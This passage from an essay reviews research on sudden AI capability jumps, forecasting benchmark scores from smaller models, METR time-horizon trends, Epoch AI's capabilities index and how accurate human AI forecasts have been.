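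The copies that scored near zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and many of the successful ones had learned little more than that. This difference between models is real and fairly sudden, but it hardly amounts to learning a new field of knowledge. Resetting a few layers also only approximates training a model from scratch.

In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions. Scores clustered around 70% for models with three layers. With six layers, the models learned the correct rule and scored 100% in most runs, but in some runs they learned a wrong rule and scored zero.

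Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the most sudden BIG-Bench jumps appeared under metrics other than exact matching and multiple-choice grading. Zhao and colleagues say that these results remain emergent according to Schaeffer and colleagues, but that reads too much into the figure, because some of those other metrics are sharp as well. Zhao and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence for real jumps.

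Their results matter for testing before release because a developer trains very few frontier models, and each only once. If a model fails a test for a dangerous skill, the skill may be out of reach at that size, or the run may have been unlucky and another with the same budget could produce a model that passes. A rule that relies on the previous model having shown no dangerous skill, such as the white paper's comparison with the largest model known to be safe, would have to allow for this. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in frontier models, where chance may matter less because they train on an enormous amount of varied text.

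### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such switches. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved copies from each training run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

In one task, a model was given a sequence, then the same sequence without its last token, and had to supply that token. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. In the individual runs that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and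 the next. Most copies are 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing grading can't explain these jumps.

The sudden rise coincided with a change in the attention heads. The relevant heads had spread their weight almost evenly over the text, but after the jump one attended to the previous token and another to the place to copy from. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the version of the model saved just before it. The earlier version recovered most of the later one's performance. They found similar behaviour in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

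They then built artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one, a model had to work out each output bit from a few input bits. With 16 input bits, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly each time the model found the pattern for another output bit. With 32 input bits, models almost always failed to learn any but the simplest versions of the task within 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the 16-bit model's attention towards the right pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that models spend the flat stretches searching for the pattern, and that the rest of the calculation is easy once they find it.

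This is the clearest evidence that some jumps happen in the model and not only in the score, but it covers only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their tests use a single example, because the jump comes at different moments for different examples of the same task. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would average over those moments and could show a fairly gentle rise. Some researchers explain the smooth fall in loss the same way, as the sum of many small, sudden changes.

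Here, the skill appeared suddenly during the training of a model of fixed size. Models of different sizes differed in how early and how reliably they acquired it. For a regulator, this supports testing during training, which Anderljung and colleagues recommended and Amodei's principles include, more than it supports the idea that the next larger model will have abilities nobody could have imagined.

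### "Debunked" in a letter to NIST

Schaeffer and colleagues' work entered political debate in a simpler form than in their paper. According to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer thought people could perhaps stop worrying about the emergence described in FLI's open letter. He said there was no evidence that in larger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper's limitations section is more cautious and leaves open that some abilities do emerge.

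The boldest version came from leaders of the House Science Committee. On 14 December 2023, they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute under Biden's executive order. The signatories, listed in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), were the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four subcommittee leaders, including Jay Obernolte, whose draft federal AI law followed in 2026. They urged NIST to be careful about the quality of the AI safety research it funded. As an example of poor quality, they cited a finding about emergence that had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

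CSET takes the debunked work to be *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues. But the letter's third footnote cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the Microsoft researchers' 2023 study of an early version of GPT-4, as the work that Schaeffer and colleagues had debunked. FLI had cited the same study in its open letter.

The footnote is wrong about what Schaeffer and colleagues examined. Their paper doesn't cite the Microsoft study, and the largest model in their arithmetic tests was GPT-3. The Microsoft researchers mostly described how one model handled a wide range of problems. They had no scores from a series of smaller models, so there was no jump that another metric might have shown to be gradual improvement. Token edit distance therefore gives no reason to doubt their conclusions, though there were other good reasons, such as Melanie Mitchell's.

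CSET's reading gives the committee a more sensible target, but "debunked" is still too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two metrics account for most of the jumps on Wei's list, and that on some tasks a different score reveals steady progress. They didn't show that Wei and colleagues had reported false scores, and Wei and colleagues had warned about exact matching a year earlier. "Rigorous" is also generous to a derivation that assumes independent errors, although the experiments don't depend on it.

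The mistake mattered because the letter was addressed to NIST, whose job is measurement. If a change of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, an agency that tests models needs better metrics, larger tests and several ways of scoring the same answers, and that takes research money. The committee could have cited Schaeffer and colleagues' paper as a reason to fund such work, but used it to cast doubt on the field instead.

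The research institute Data & Society repeated the doubt in a broader form. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the committee's letter for the view that AI safety tools and methods, and claims about AI itself, "are contested and lack scientific validity". The response recommended that NIST build agreement on empirically sound methods. But Schaeffer and colleagues had tested one claim about how scores change with scale, and their paper doesn't support a judgment about safety methods in general.

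## Can a model's abilities be forecast from smaller models?

An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable, so the evidence on metrics and random seeds doesn't settle whether jumps can be predicted. The direct test is to train small models, use them to forecast how a larger one will score, and check the forecast. Researchers can now make such forecasts fairly well for ordinary benchmarks if they train all the models the same way. They have much less evidence about forecasting dangerous abilities.

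### From compute to loss to score

Most forecasts take two steps. The forecaster predicts the larger model's loss, then converts that loss into a score on a task. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the first step they fitted the curve

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

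where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A, B, α and β are constants that come from the fit. L is the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, which says more about the task than its loss on general text does. The second step uses an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

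Here a, b, k and L₀ also come from the fit. Accuracy stays near the level of random guessing while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near its maximum.

To fit the curves, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models, and the larger target took roughly 200 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model on the ladder. The forecasts came within 2 percentage points on four of eight tasks, including MMLU, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training data, without first predicting loss, gave an average error of more than 30 points.

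Most of the large errors began in the first step. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the method overestimated the loss by 13% for the smaller target and 16% for the larger, so its accuracy forecasts were too low. Forecasts were also worse on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated a lot between saved copies late in training. This is useful because a developer can measure the fluctuation before training the large model.

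The second step worked well partly because of how Bhagia and colleagues posed the questions. They took the option whose full text had the highest probability under the model as its answer. When models must instead name a letter from A to D, they don't beat guessing until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of models ending at 1.3 billion would have shown no improvement to extrapolate. The standard method therefore works worst for abilities that small models lack altogether, which are the ones the policy argument is about.

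### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two earlier forecasts across much larger gaps in compute. In one, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made this very accurate prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results.

The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a computer can check a model's answers by running them. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

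−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training ended. They were nearly all accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI had to leave out problems that the small models almost never solved, because it couldn't estimate their pass rates. It had forecast how a weak ability would grow, which is easier than forecasting when a missing one will appear. The company acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", citing Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on the test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so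 a forecaster relying on the earlier results could have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Why many scores resist forecasting

Clean trends on individual tasks are less common than the successful forecasts suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Only the sudden rises are capability jumps, so much of the unpredictability comes from the other patterns.

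Small differences in method also changed the trends. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure loss on a common text. When they switched that common text from web pages to computer code, the comparison between two training collections reversed on one task. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

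The 39% figure may not hold for other tasks or larger models, since it comes from one set of tasks and fairly small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho also allow that better methods may overcome the difficulty. In one project, scores on a yes-or-no reading test seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The other project covered a wider range and found a trend. Scores averaged over many tasks are also steadier than scores on single tasks. Averages help a company decide whether a larger model is worth buying, but a regulator worried about one skill needs a forecast for that skill.

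Schaeffer's 2023 paper had traced many jumps to the choice of metric. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why these capabilities are hard to predict. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed training compute.

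On one benchmark of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers counted only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. It fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

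The wrong options cause this loss of predictability. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer has become twice as probable, but the model now chooses the wrong one. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong answer, which can't be read from the general loss curve. The Brier score, which had removed some of the apparent jumps in 2023, did not restore the relation with compute, so a smooth score isn't necessarily predictable. These results are for single questions, though, and much of the noise cancels out over a whole test, as the close forecasts of MMLU show.

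Forecasting loss from very small models requires careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns. They could not find a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a developer who tunes them badly may think that a trend has broken down when it hasn't.

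Even well-tuned scaling laws gave different forecasts when the researchers extended them far enough. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because each gave a different estimate of the lowest loss a model can reach. The study also relies on the link that Du and colleagues, among others, had found between loss and ability in models trained on the same data. That link breaks when the data changes, and developers change their data all the time, which limits how long an old set of small models stays useful for forecasting.

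### Looking below zero

Several methods try to find signs of an ability in models that seem to lack it. The simplest is to ask the same question many more times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep trying a question until it answered correctly, up to about 100,000 attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 50,000 has an estimated success rate of 0.002%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used the results to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their formula had the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 formula linking accuracy to model size.

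The forecast for HumanEval was 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. For a task of guessing films from emojis, the same procedure gave a forecast of 0.31%, about a fifth higher than the model's score of 0.26%.

On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, improvement accelerated with size, exceeding what the rule predicts. Long chains of steps don't explain this. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the rule, the task as a whole will improve more slowly than the rule predicts, because the hardest step limits overall performance. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over in larger models. This fits their curves, but they didn't look for the mechanisms inside the models. If this explanation is right, a forecast based on smaller models can be much too low.

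Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used further training instead of repeated attempts. They took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which did little better than guessing on four benchmarks, and trained each copy on examples of the task. Scores then began to rise in weaker copies, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker the copy could be. They fitted this shift with

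E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which improvement starts after training on D examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without extra training. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters then confirmed the forecasts to within 0.1 nats, the unit in which researchers usually measure loss.

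That narrow margin can correspond to a large difference in scale. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems. They predicted this would happen 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated to mean a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the forecast against.

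Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts the text of a correct solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a fairly high probability to each step of an expert's answer, given the steps before it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, computed 80 measures of this kind, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. They chose the measure that extrapolated best within the early part of a training run and used it to forecast the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks. Their average error was less than half that of forecasts from loss or compute. However, the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one they were off by 7 points while the forecast from compute alone was almost exact.

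The furthest extrapolation comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which made benchmarks easier by giving small models varying amounts of help. The researchers showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, showed it the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that scored near zero without it. A little more help had much the same effect as a little more scale, so the researchers could fit a single surface relating accuracy to both and use it to predict how a large model would score without help.

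They tested this on mathematical word problems. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP scored 25.9%, and their estimate, based only on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, was within 3 points of that score. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' scores gave an estimate 13 points too low.

| Study | What the method needs | Distance forecast, in training compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Answers that a computer can check, and many attempts | About 2.6 times | 0.05% to 19% of the score |
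| Snell and colleagues | Hundreds or more examples of the task for further training | 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on the task | Within 0.1 nats of the true starting point |
| Patel and colleagues | Expert solutions | 18 times, within one training run | 2.4 points, against 5.9 from loss and 5.5 from compute |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Worked solutions and, for the longest forecast, a stronger model | 1,000 times | Within 3 points |

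The distances aren't strictly comparable, since Patel and colleagues followed a single model and the others forecast the abilities of larger models. But the thousandfold result is a real advance on the fourfold limit of 2024, and it concerns an ability that the small models barely had. Across a broader set of models and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

With one model at each level of compute, the average forecast error on the word problems was 10.2 points. Training more models with different random seeds reduced it to 3.3. The large model already existed, so this was a test on held-out results and not a public prediction of something unknown. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times more than 10²³, and van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test models that large.

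Forecasters can also predict scores without choosing a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of public models to predict how a benchmark score will continue. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. The method can follow scores that stall or decline, which many formulas can't, but it learns from how scores behaved in the past and needs part of a curve before it can predict the rest.

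### Forecasting a single training run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried the narrower task of predicting when one training run would acquire one ability, induction. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence by copying, much as in the task that Baherwani and colleagues used. Earlier research had shown that before a model acquires this ability, part of it learns to attend to the previous token.

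Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A precursor to induction crossed a fixed level a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15% of the steps to induction remaining. The models learned induction in almost exactly the order they had developed the precursor. Training loss predicted this order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

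To check for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, for instance because their text contained no repetition. The warning sign did not appear in these models. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. In that language, the warning sign appeared in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Also requiring an early sign of copying behaviour removed the false alarms.

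The rule also held on new runs. Howe set the predicted interval before training, and it contained the true time in 10 of 10 cases for a wider model and 9 of 10 for a new language. The fixed gap of 975 steps no longer held when the learning rate or the amount of text per step changed, so Howe replaced it with a ratio. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor appeared, and a range around that ratio held in all five further runs.

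These models are tiny, and the original 30 runs varied so little that someone who always guessed the midpoint of their range would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe acknowledges the larger gap between this experiment and frontier models. Nobody knows a precursor for most of the abilities that cause concern, and a company that trains one huge model has no matching runs in which the ability can't develop. Still, the study adds a decent standard for warning signs, which should come with a lead time, a margin of error and a rate of false alarms.

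### Dangerous abilities and later training

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to use small versions of a model to predict dangerous abilities before training the full one. The forecasts described here cover school science, mathematics, programming exercises and similar tasks. Applying these methods to hacking or biological weapons takes more than changing the test questions.

Cost is one obstacle to such forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at a simulated network attack in a UK AI Security Institute test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, the 100,000 attempts that Hu, Liu and colleagues allowed for one question would cost $300 million to $500 million. Small models are cheaper to run, but tests like this will still have far fewer attempts than a programming exercise.

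The other methods need material that may be dangerous or may not exist. Hints and proxy metrics require a correct solution. No such solution exists for tasks that no expert can yet do, and few people should write complete instructions for a weapon, even to test models. Further training on the task would teach the model the skill that the developer hopes it lacks. Experts would also have to agree on what counts as partial success, and there may be no obvious way to score it on a smooth scale, as the RAND experiment on planning biological attacks showed.

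Hacking may be the easiest place to start, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt at a long task and letting the model finish the task. They think such work on safety tests would be especially worthwhile, though they didn't try it themselves. Even then, someone has to name an ability and build a test for it before anyone can forecast it, so better forecasting would leave fewer abilities unpredictable but do little about those discovered late.

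Training after pretraining also makes forecasting harder. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In 2023, OpenAI found that this hardly changed GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exam questions. Reinforcement learning has since become a main way of teaching models to reason, so a forecast that ends with pretraining can miss a good part of what the finished model can do. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, forecast models that hadn't yet gone through the later stages.

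Recent work has begun to close this gap. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pretraining loss predicts the level it reaches after reinforcement learning, while the amount of pretraining data predicts how fast it improves. These results are for average reward, so they don't show which skills improve. The hint method also worked on finished models, but it extrapolated from their size, not from how much reinforcement learning they had received.

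*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well a model with a given pretraining budget could perform after further training, which is closer to what a regulator would ask. The study fits an S-shaped upper boundary to benchmark scores and finds that the performance attainable after further training is much more predictable than that of the pretrained model, with a calibration error of 2.2% on models outside the fitted range. The best performance anyone can get from a model matters more for safety than its typical score. But the boundary reflects the training methods people have already used, and a better method could raise it without more pretraining compute.

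## How well have trends and expert panels forecast AI progress?

The forecasts that reach policymakers usually predict AI progress by calendar date, not by training compute. They estimate, for example, how long a task a model will be able to complete next year, or when AI will match professionals. These forecasts combine the effects of everything that changes from year to year, including compute, data and training methods. The forecaster doesn't need to know which of these drives progress, but the forecast fails when one of them speeds up or slows down.

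### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that Amodei suggested as an outside evaluator. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model is usually several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

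METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

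where t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the horizon. Setting t equal to h gives 50%. If β were 1, the model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The average also hides a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

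In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. From 2023 onwards it had doubled about every 131 days, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. The older set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for the same recent period, or less than fivefold growth a year, so a good part of the apparent speed depends on which tasks are included.

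The new set was soon too easy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls it nearly saturated. Progress also outpaced a prediction by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

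She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that range spans about 16 months of progress. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, the chart could show that models were still improving but gave little information about how fast.

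The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis could not test.

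A steady doubling time also needn't mean steady improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model improving at its usual pace would seem to leap ahead on a time-horizon chart as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

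### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, avoids the shortage of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen of them, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, roughly as

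score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. New, harder benchmarks can join the index as old ones fill up, and two models can be compared even if nobody gave them the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the distance between those two fixes the size of a point.

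By September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The earlier line, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, had risen by 6 points a year. In September 2024, the new line starts nearly 5 points above the old one, a one-off gain equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

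The trend broke once in three and a half years. Extending the old trend line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, well below the 162 that Claude Fable 5 scored.

The break was also hard to recognise when it happened. The first reasoning model on the new line, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was inside the 90% prediction interval around the old trend. Its successor, o1, scored clearly above that interval three months later. This comparison overstates what a forecaster could have known at the time, because Epoch AI fitted the old line using models released as late as February 2025.

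Since then the line has held up well. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to 9 June 2026 and projected a score of 165.8 for 17 September. On 16 September Epoch AI reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. The match was closer than expected, given the projection's 90% prediction interval of 162.5 to 171.5. Individual scores are also uncertain, and the interval for Claude Fable 5's score is more than 6 points wide, equivalent to about five months of progress.

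### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Amodei wrote in September that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer. Epoch AI's index shows little evidence of this. No model released between mid-June and mid-August scored higher than Claude Fable 5, and GPT-6 Astra then brought the top score back to the trend line.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), had looked for speed-ups more systematically. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures, including METR's time horizon, had accelerated, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted them best. But several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had shifted once to a faster rate or was still speeding up. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning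 puzzles that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning.

The evidence for a speed-up in 2026 comes from inside one company. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, the Associated Press reported on 5 November (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They measured progress on "well specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and judged that Anthropic had gained as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

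METR estimated that progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* state that AECI covers around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores.

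In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI was helping to build AI, though it had no decisive evidence for this. It also warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. Readers can't check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

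Epoch AI's public index allows a rough comparison. The top score among Anthropic's released models rose about 26 points between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025, or 13 a year, and about 17 points in the following year. The yearly gain increased but fell well short of doubling. Both findings could be right, since METR's drew on unreleased models and different tests.

The shape of the speed-up is also somewhat uncertain. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The difference matters for forecasts because only a steeper slope keeps widening the gap from the old trend.

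Even with full access, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

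METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models lagged on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

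Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam is criticizing other people's extrapolations of METR's chart, which go beyond what METR says it can measure. He also discusses the objection that many of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible as set, in which case no model could reach 80% on them. Even after large corrections for such problems, a 33-fold gap could remain substantial.

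Revenue is another outside measure of AI progress, but it can be misleading. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, without either company speeding up. The same could happen to any trend line that follows whichever developer is ahead.

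### What human forecasters got wrong

Human forecasters have predicted AI benchmark results poorly, even though they can consider information that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method. Their errors have mostly been in the same direction.

Steinhardt, whose 2021 essay on emergent behaviour had asked people to think a decade ahead, commissioned professional forecasters that summer through the company Hypermind. They predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022 and later dates. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that two of the four results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time of the forecast was about 7%. The forecasters expected 52% in 2025, but Google's Minerva nearly reached that in 2022. Progress was slower than they expected on robustness,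 meaning a model's ability to classify images correctly after someone has tampered with them. This is unwelcome because robustness is closer to safety than to capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. One of these questions was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the median superforecaster had not expected until 2035.

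| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest: robustness of image classifiers, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| Tournament of 2022: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 | Too low |
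| METR's trial of 2025: effect of AI on programmers' working time | 38% to 39% less (outside experts) | 19% more | Too high |

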